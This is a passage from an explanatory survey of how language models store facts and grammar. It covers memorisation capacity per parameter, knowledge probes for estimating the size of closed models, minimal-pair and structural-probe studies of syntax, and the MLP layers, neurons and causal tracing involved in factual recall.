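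The experiment by He and colleagues qualifies this result. Their models were trained on every triple in one fixed format, with the labels "Subject", "Relation" and "Object". After a little training on ordinary questions, they still answered new questions better than versions that had not been trained on the triples. But these models had already been pretrained on a lot of ordinary text, which may have contained some of the same facts in other words. The near-zero figure comes from models trained only on biographies. Some of the recall failures in large commercial models could be due to facts that have only one common wording.

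### Memorising random text

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information a model keeps about its training text, whether or not that information is a fact. A correct output doesn't show that the model memorised it, since a model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorised the number or calculated it.

They therefore separate memorisation, which is information about the particular texts in the training data, from generalisation, which is information about the patterns that produce such texts. They measure memorisation by comparing the trained model with a reference model that captures the general patterns. If a sentence's penalty is 60 bits under the reference model and 20 bits under the trained model, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. If the penalty under the trained model is 60 bits or more, the memorised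 amount is zero.

Random text contains no patterns, so anything a model stores about it must be memorisation. Morris and colleagues built sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of sequences until the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits did not store data.

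On real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. With still more text, they memorised less and predicted new text better. Once the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. This is further reason to doubt that completing a passage proves a model has stored it, although these models were far smaller than the ones Calderon and colleagues tested.

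The capacity figure also implies that a modern model can keep little of its training text word for word. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model could hold about 29 billion bits. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so it has about 0.002 bits of capacity per token.

### Why the estimates differ

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different things. Morris and colleagues, who reported 3.6, count everything a model retains about a sequence, and the model only has to continue the sequence in its original order. Allen-Zhu and Li, who reported 2, count only facts. Their models also have to learn the sentence templates and connect each name with its details in any order, which uses parameters without adding to the count. The training also differed, and neither experiment shows how much each difference contributes to the gap. Morris and colleagues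 describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate "via quantization", but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the penalties of 16-bit models and reduced the precision only in a later test.

A third estimate is lower than both, with capacity growing by about 0.785 bits for each added parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' definition of capacity to a family of transformers with two layers and one attention head. Each input looks like a division problem, but the correct answer is a token picked at random.

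| Experiment | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Facts in varied sentences | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Facts in varied sentences | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Every token of a random sequence | about 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | One random answer per input | about 0.785 |

Song and Ye's results also suggest why repetition matters so much. The time their models needed to memorise a set of answers grew exponentially with the share of capacity the answers filled. Their fitted formula predicts that a model needs about 37 passes through data that fill a tenth of its capacity, but about 3,100 if the data fill half.

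Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which they call a universal rule, held across the network designs they tested with enough training, but it does not carry over to other data and training methods. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the three estimates range from 5.5 billion to 25 billion bits. None of the experiments used the mixture of text on which developers train real models.

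### Estimating the size of a closed model

Companies such as OpenAI do not publish the parameter counts of their strongest models. But if the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, a model that can recall many obscure facts must be large. Bojie Li (2026) uses this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to estimate a model's size from its answers alone. The probes are questions, not classifiers that read activations.

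The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, on subjects such as the year a bridge opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Six models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. After removing 89 faulty questions, Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line:

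A = 0.159 · log₁₀ N + constant

Here A is the share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers, and N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in N adds about 16 percentage points to A. Solving the equation for N gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This estimate relies entirely on the comparison with open models and does not use the number of bits per parameter.

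The comparison works only if a model can't infer the answers from other knowledge. Li excluded questions that a rule can answer, and noted that a founding year still takes about 9 bits when only the rough era is known. Rare facts must also have appeared about as often in the closed model's training as in that of open models of the same size, and the closed model must answer without a search tool. The line must also stay straight above 1 trillion parameters, where Li could check it against open models of only two sizes.

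The method also assumes that models give the answers stored in their parameters. By Li's formula, a five-point drop in the score halves the estimated size, so frequent refusals can make the estimate far too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1%, which would make the newer model less than a twentieth of the older one's size. But in tier 5 the newer model refused 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. Thinking before answering can also change the score. It added 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, enough to multiply its estimated size by 12, though the average gain across models was only 2.3 points.

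The estimates also depend heavily on the scoring. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Its scoring subtracted points for wrong answers but, contrary to the description in the text, raised any negative tier score to zero. This helped small models, which guess more often, and so flattened the line, making a high score correspond to a much larger model. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, removed this adjustment and 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, and the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. They warn against trusting that figure too. In his reply, Li recalculated the size under several scoring rules, got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and agreed that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. The figure of 4.7 trillion comes from his revised version, which no longer subtracts points.

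Li found that newer open models know hardly more rare facts than older ones of the same size, and this finding held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made. In the revised version, which covers 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on rare facts rose by 0.13 points a month at equal size, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month at equal size.

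## What do models know about grammar, and how is it measured?

A fill-in test suits facts because each question has a short correct answer, but a question about grammar rarely has just one. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model could correctly continue with "are", "were", "fell" or "that". Researchers therefore use behavioural tests, which check whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, and probes, which check whether its activations contain information about the structure of the sentence.

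### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet is rusty". The model passes if

log P(grammatical sentence) > log P(ungrammatical sentence)

The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" 0.05, and then gives "rusty" 0.01 after "are" and 0.02 after "is". The first five words are the same in both sentences, so their probabilities cancel out. The remaining probability is 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 with "are" and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 with "is", so the model passes. The pair is hard because the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular and would fit "is".

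*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known collection of minimal pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it in from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The table gives percentage scores for some of these areas, where guessing would score 50. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, and GPT-2 is a transformer from 2019.

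| Area | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 5-gram | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Words like "ever" | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
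| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Limits on moving question words | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 12 areas | | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 was about as good as people at agreement, but much worse than them at rules that depend on meaning or on the structure of the whole sentence.

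The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so oddness cannot explain a difference in probability. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticises the templates for varying sentence structure too little. This objection is harder to answer, because a shortcut that works for one pair may work for all 1,000 in its set.

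### Reading a parse tree from activations

Linguists often describe a sentence as a dependency tree, in which a link connects each word to the word it depends on. In "Cats often chase mice", the words "cats", "often" and "mice" all depend on "chase". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Cats" and "chase" have a distance of 1, although "often" stands between them. "Cats" and "often" are next to each other but have a distance of 2, because the path goes through "chase".

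Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's activations contain these distances. Their structural probe is a single matrix B that transforms the activation vector h of every word. The squared distance between two transformed vectors should equal the tree distance:

d(i, j) = ‖B hᵢ − B hⱼ‖²

For our four words, these transformed vectors would give a perfect match:

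| Word | Transformed vector | Squared distance to "cats" | Tree distance to "cats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| often | (0, 1, 0) | 1² + 1² = 2 | 2 |
| chase | (0, 0, 0) | 1² = 1 | 1 |
| mice | (0, 0, 1) | 1² + 1² = 2 | 2 |

Ordinary distances could not match this tree. "Cats", "often" and "mice" would each have to lie one unit from "chase" and two units from each other. Two of them could lie on opposite sides of "chase", but the third could not then be two units from both.

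To train the probe, researchers take sentences with known trees and adjust B until the squared distances are as close as possible to the tree distances, while leaving the language model unchanged. For a new sentence, a program computes the squared distances between all the words and connects the closest pairs first, skipping any link that would close a loop. The score is the share of correct links. Suppose the probe puts "cats" and "often" at 0.8, "often" and "chase" at 1.0, "chase" and "mice" at 1.0, and "cats" and "chase" at 1.1, with the other pairs further apart. The program would link the first three pairs and skip the fourth, so two of its three links would be correct.

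Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and ELMo (an older, non-transformer model), but not for their baselines. They took this as evidence that the vectors contain entire syntax trees. The distances determine which words are linked, as *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves, but they don't show which of two linked words depends on the other, or whether "cats" is the subject or the object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) therefore introduces a "polar probe", which also uses the direction from one transformed vector to another to identify the type of link.

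### Does the probe learn the task by itself?

A probe for word classes could simply memorise that "walk" is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random word class and kept it the same in all sentences, so that "cats" might always count as a preposition. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang compared probes on the first layer of ELMo:

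| Probe | Real word classes | Random word classes | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the large network could have memorised most of the answers. The control also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may therefore come from making individual words easier for the probe to identify.

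Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a simple lookup table is the best possible solution to the control task. A lookup table isn't enough for real word classes, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes used a random model instead of the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the model's activations as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

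Another concern is that a probe might use the meanings of words to guess the structure. For example, a probe that has learned that cats chase mice can link these words without relying much on grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested this with "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep English grammar but use invented words, and the probes performed worse on them than on ordinary sentences.

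### Removing a grammatical property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that a probe can read from its activations. They removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, and checked whether BERT's word predictions got worse. To remove it, they trained a linear probe to find the directions that reveal the property, removed those directions from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe could do hardly better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

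Removing directions can harm a model whatever information they carry. For comparison, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. The last three columns show how often BERT predicted the right word:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Nothing removed | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Broad word class | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
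| Detailed word class | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Type of dependency | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

The probe could identify phrase starts quite accurately, but removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Removing information about broad word class lowered the model's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than five. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal, though six is a small number for such a test.

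BERT's accuracy was so high in this experiment because it could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.0% before they removed anything. Removing broad word class lowered it to 33.3%, while removing the random directions lowered it only to 54.6%, so BERT also seems to use word class to predict hidden words.

The evidence that BERT uses dependency types to predict words is much weaker. Removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and almost any removal on that scale would ruin the predictions. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.7% after removing either dependency types or random directions. Elazar and colleagues still conclude that dependency types matter for word prediction, although by their own rule an equal effect is not evidence of use.

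The zero effect for phrase starts is limited evidence too. Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before the final prediction, so earlier layers may already have used it. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find.

### Probe accuracy and performance on minimal pairs

If a model's grammar is based on the trees that probes extract, models whose trees are easier to extract should do better on minimal pairs. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* with 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the structural probe and two variants on each model, used the probes to parse the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, and compared the probe scores with the models' BLiMP scores.

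None of the three probes significantly predicted the overall BLiMP score. Models with ten percentage points higher accuracy on the structural probe scored only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average, and differences in probe accuracy explained about 5% of the variation between models. Of the 13 areas in the study's version of BLiMP, only the agreement of reflexive pronouns was significantly related to probe accuracy, and only for two of the probes.

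Even that result may be a coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover how similar two words are in a fixed table of word vectors, where each word has the same vector in every sentence. This probe should reveal nothing about sentence structure, yet it significantly predicted how well models handled irregular verb forms such as "broken".

They then looked at individual links in four difficult sets of sentences, such as the link between "prints" and "aggravate" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", where the verb has to agree with "prints". If the model relies on the structure that the probe reads, it should usually choose the right verb form when the probe finds this link, and fail more often when the probe doesn't. But in three of the four sets, the two results disagreed for roughly 40–60% of the sentences in most models, which is close to the 50% expected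 from two coin tosses.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 32 models, which could be too few to detect a modest relationship, and they did not change any activations to see what the models use. Their results show that a probe score is a poor substitute for a behavioural test. The results don't rule out that models use some representation of structure to choose verbs, because the probe itself may have decoded the sentence's structure incorrectly.

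### When syntactic probes go wrong

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined such misreadings. They trained the structural probe and the polar probe on ordinary English sentences, using activations from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Then they tested the probes on 80,000 generated sentences that vary one difficulty at a time.

The distance between subject and verb had the largest effect on the probes' accuracy. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from the verb without adding another noun. Moving the two words three positions apart lowered accuracy on their link by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe.

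Links deeper in the tree were also harder to find. In ordinary sentences, the probes' advantage over the model's untransformed activations had disappeared at a depth of ten. But distance mattered more than depth when the deeper links were also shorter. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are the deepest pair but also the closest together. The probes found such inner links more easily than the outer ones.

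Nouns other than the subject caused errors even in short sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link both "keys" and "cabinet" to the verb. They made more errors when the verb had the wrong form, and when both nouns were singular or both plural. Earlier studies of next-word prediction found that a second noun of the same number makes language models more confident about the verb form. Such a noun can therefore make the task easier for the model but harder for the probe, which is one way that probe scores and the model's behaviour could differ.

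Word predictability had little effect on the probes. This is consistent with the Jabberwocky results, since unexpected English words, unlike invented ones, still appeared in the training data of the model and probe. The probes also found far more correct links than a baseline that linked words by their positions, so they detect some structure.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several reasons for the errors. Most links in the probes' training sentences connect neighbouring words, which may teach a probe to favour such links. A model may also represent syntax in a form that no linear probe can read accurately, or sometimes represent the sentence wrongly. Training probes on more sentences with long-distance links would help test the first explanation.

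### Well-studied and neglected areas

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer models, published up to July 2025. Of these articles, 69% test only English, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. The articles cover agreement, word classes and tree structure much more than negation, ellipsis, or the rules for which noun a pronoun can refer to.

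On BLiMP, the transformers in the review scored 72% on average, and larger models generally did better. The median score was above 85% in every area of grammatical agreement, but below 75% for pronoun reference, quantifiers, words like "ever", the limits on moving question words, and which objects a verb allows. The best model matched or beat people in seven of the 11 areas the review compared, so the low medians partly reflect weak models. Models that did well in one area tended to do well in others.

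For other languages, Graichen and colleagues analysed 1,557 scores from studies that did not use standard benchmarks, covering 113 languages. Accuracy rose by about seven percentage points with each step on a scale of how many digital resources a language has. But the studies used different sentences, and one study supplied 77% of the scores on agreement, so the size of this increase is uncertain.

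Of 147 probing studies, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. This rate differed little between areas of grammar, whereas the models' behaviour varied considerably. Researchers publish positive results more often than negative ones, which may have raised the success rate. Only 19% of the studies changed something inside a model to test its effect.

### Grammatical competence and its internal form

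In behavioural tests, many models reliably prefer the correct form in English agreement, including in generated sentences that they are unlikely to have memorised. It is less clear whether they have learned a general rule, because Graichen and colleagues note that performance on agreement often falls with rare or invented words. Few of these results concern the strongest models of 2026.

How models represent this knowledge internally is less certain. The probes show that activations contain information about which words belong together, and the removal experiment suggests that BERT uses word classes. Neither result shows that a model builds a complete parse tree and uses it to predict a verb. For example, an attention head could copy the information that "keys" is plural into the position before the verb, and the model could then predict "are" without representing the rest of the tree.

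A 2024 experiment by Ferrando and Costa-Jussà, which Graichen and colleagues describe, fits this simpler account. It identified components of Gemma 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, that handle subject–verb agreement in both English and Spanish. Shifting these components' activations on Spanish sentences in the direction of their English activations switched the predicted verb between singular and plural. The model therefore uses some of the same information about grammatical number in both languages. The experiment does not establish whether Gemma also needs a tree to find the subject.

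## Which parts of the network produce a remembered fact?

The components found in Gemma 2B handle a grammar rule. Researchers have used related methods to find the components that produce facts. Much of this work starts from the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the two matrices of an MLP layer as a memory. Each row of the first matrix is a key, a pattern that the layer compares with the residual stream. The corresponding row of the second matrix is a value, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream when the key matches. Without the constant terms that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes, the formula is

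MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the residual stream at one position, kᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th key and value, and f is the function that suppresses weak values, for example by setting negative numbers to zero. A neuron is one unit of the layer together with its key and value, and f(x · kᵢ) is its activation.

Suppose the residual stream has only four numbers. The first two show how strongly the text concerns Germany and France, and the last two raise the logits of "Berlin" and "Paris". The layer has two neurons:

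| Neuron | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1.5, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1.5) |

Suppose x is (3, 1, 0, 0) after the text "The capital of Germany is". The first key gives 3 − 1 = 2, and the second gives −3 + 1 = −2, which f sets to zero. The layer therefore outputs 2 × (0, 0, 1.5, 0) = (0, 0, 3, 0). Adding this to x makes the residual stream (3, 1, 3, 0), which favours "Berlin".

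To see what real keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 from a model with 16 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred at least three times among a key's 25 beginnings, and found at least one for every key. One key in the first layer matched texts ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched texts about television shows. The patterns were mostly repeated words up to layer 9 and shared topics in higher layers.

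The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value by the model's final matrix gives a score for every possible next token. If a neuron stores a prediction, the top-scoring token should be the one that followed the text that activated the neuron most. The two tokens matched for almost no neurons in the first ten layers and for at most about 3.5% in the upper layers, which is still far more than the 0.0004% expected by chance. The test is strict because it compares one token with one text, and the final matrix may not be the right way to read values from lower layers.

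A layer's output also rarely comes from one neuron. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's output differed from the top token for every one of its values. The study supports the general idea that a layer acts as a memory, but most of the patterns it found were phrases and topics, not facts such as (Germany, capital, Berlin).

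### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, and queries such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They examined only the neurons at the position of the gap, where BERT predicts the answer. Each neuron gets a score:

Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

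Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation for the query, and P is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has a given activation. The method, called integrated gradients, raises the activation from zero to w̄ in 20 steps, measures the slope of P at each step, and multiplies the average slope by w̄. The slope at w̄ alone could understate the neuron's effect, because P may have levelled off there after rising steeply.

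Because this definition varies only one neuron, the exact integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability when that neuron is set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 at the neuron's normal activation and 0.45 at zero, the neuron's score is 0.15.

A neuron with a high score may respond to the grammar or wording of the query and not to the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues scored all neurons on several paraphrases of each query, about nine on average. For each paraphrase they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score, and then they kept only the neurons that most paraphrases had in common. For comparison, they also selected neurons by activation alone and applied the same filter. The table gives averages over 34 relations and 27,738 facts:

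| | Selected by integrated gradients | Selected by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability after setting the neurons to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change after doubling their activation | +31.17% | −1.27% |

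The changes are relative, so suppressing the neurons would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35. Other parts of the network must therefore contribute to the answer. The number of neurons per fact is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because the researchers adjusted the filter for each relation until the average was between two and five. Facts with the same relation also share more than one neuron on average, so some of these neurons may represent capitals in general rather than the capital of Ireland specifically.

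The neurons also responded to new sentences from the web. Although the word "Dublin" was hidden in both sentences, the neurons for Dublin were much more active for "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" than for "Dublin just might be the most iconic destination in all of Ireland". *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the method to models that process images as well as text.

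Storing each fact in its own neuron would waste a lot of space. A neuron in BERT-base has a key and a value of 768 numbers each, so it uses 1,536 parameters. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, these could hold about 3,000 bits, while a birthplace takes about 10. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show mathematically how an MLP can store facts more efficiently by spreading them over the same neurons. Let kⱼ now be the pattern of activations across the whole layer for fact j, and vⱼ the vector for its answer. The second matrix is a sum over all facts:

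W = Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ

When the pattern for fact i occurs, the output is

W kᵢ = (kᵢ · kᵢ) vᵢ + Σ (j ≠ i) (kⱼ · kᵢ) vⱼ

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from other facts. The interference stays small if the patterns overlap only slightly. A construction like this shows that an MLP can store facts efficiently in shared neurons, but it doesn't show that training produces this arrangement. If real models do something similar, no small set of neurons will contain a whole fact.

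### Causal tracing

Dai and colleagues looked only at the position where the model predicts the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that covers every position and layer. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters and processes text from left to right. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

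- In the clean run, the program saves all the activations.
- In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer identify the building reliably, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
- In the restored run, it adds the same noise but replaces one activation, at a chosen token and layer, with the saved one. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, the activation carries information that helps the model recall the fact.

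The effect of an activation is the probability of the correct answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL continued correctly. On average, the correct answer had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The table shows how far different restorations raised the second figure:

| Restored activation | Position | Layers | Average rise in percentage points |
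|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs | Last token of the subject | Ten, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the subject | Ten | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | Ten, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

The strong effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because the model's prediction is computed from that position. The effect at the subject's last token was a new finding. It occurs in the middle layers, mainly in the MLP outputs, and restoring these outputs alone recovers more than a third of the lost probability. Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time. The peak at layer 17 therefore reflects a broad band of layers rather than that layer alone.

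Restoring the residual stream in an early layer might help only because later MLP layers then receive a clean input. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream but kept the MLP outputs at that token as they were in the corrupted run. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers still worked almost as well as before. When they fixed the attention outputs instead, they saw no such difference between layers. This suggests that the MLP layers in the middle of the network turn the subject's name into information the model needs to answer.

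Sometimes an earlier token of the subject matters more than the last one. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive activations are at "Windows". The word "Electric" does not matter when the model recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, and "Madame" largely determines where the model says Madame de Montesson died. In another case, no band of MLP outputs within the name is decisive, and the model seems to predict that the subject played the piano because the prompt contains the word "performing".

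The overall pattern also appeared in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers had a larger effect in these models. Several kinds of noise gave similar results, as long as the noise was strong enough to disrupt the answer.

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. They tested this by changing the weights in one of the middle layers to edit facts. Other researchers dispute whether successful edits show where a fact is stored.

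### From the subject's name to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves from the subject of a prompt to the answer. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer "Apple"). They found that recall usually has three stages.

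**Gathering attributes.** The early MLP layers add information about the subject to the residual stream at its last token, "Music". Geva, Bastings and colleagues showed this by multiplying the residual stream at this token by the model's final matrix, as if the model had to predict the next token from there. They counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In the upper-middle layers, the share approached 50%. Averaging the subject's token embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so most of the information came from later processing. For Iron Man, the top tokens at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

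Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. However, the measure counts related words, many of which are not facts about the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Gathering many attributes at this point makes sense because, in a left-to-right model, the position of "Music" receives nothing from the words after it. The processing there has to be the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the company's owner, founder or headquarters.

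Information from the non-subject words, such as the relation "owned by", reaches the final token in earlier layers than information about the subject does. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found this order by blocking attention from the final token to chosen earlier tokens. They set the raw attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero after the softmax. Blocking the non-subject words reduced the probability of the answer by at most 35–45%, while blocking the subject in higher layers reduced it by up to 60%. The order was the same when the prompt mentioned the relation before the subject.

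**Extracting the answer.** Attention heads in the upper layers use both pieces of information to select an attribute. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer produced an output at the final token whose top-scoring word was the model's eventual answer. At least one MLP layer did so in 31.3% of the prompts. The share for attention layers fell to 30.2% when attention to the subject was blocked, and to 31.5% when attention to the other words was blocked.

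Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens associated with the subject, so the heads do more than copy the strongest association. They also depend on the attributes gathered earlier, because replacing the subject's vector with one from an early layer reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

These results add to Meng and colleagues' account, in which attention mainly moves what the MLP layers have recalled. For about 30% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, Geva, Bastings and colleagues found an attention head whose own parameters link the subject to the answer. Some facts therefore appear to be partly stored in attention layers.

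The three stages do not explain every correct answer. In almost a third of the prompts, no attention layer had the answer as its top token. Several layers may each have contributed a little, or an MLP layer may have supplied the answer. Reading activations with the final matrix is also unreliable in early layers. Blocked information may already have moved to other tokens, so the researchers blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J to limit this leakage.

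### Neurons for individual people and places

If early MLP layers gather facts about a subject, some of their neurons might respond to that subject whatever the question. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for these "entity neurons" in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. Unlike the knowledge neurons in BERT, which were supposed to respond to one fact in different wordings, an entity neuron should respond to one person, place or thing in prompts about different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump".

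Yona and colleagues recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed it as z, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. The score of a neuron is

S = (mean of z)² ÷ (standard deviation of z)

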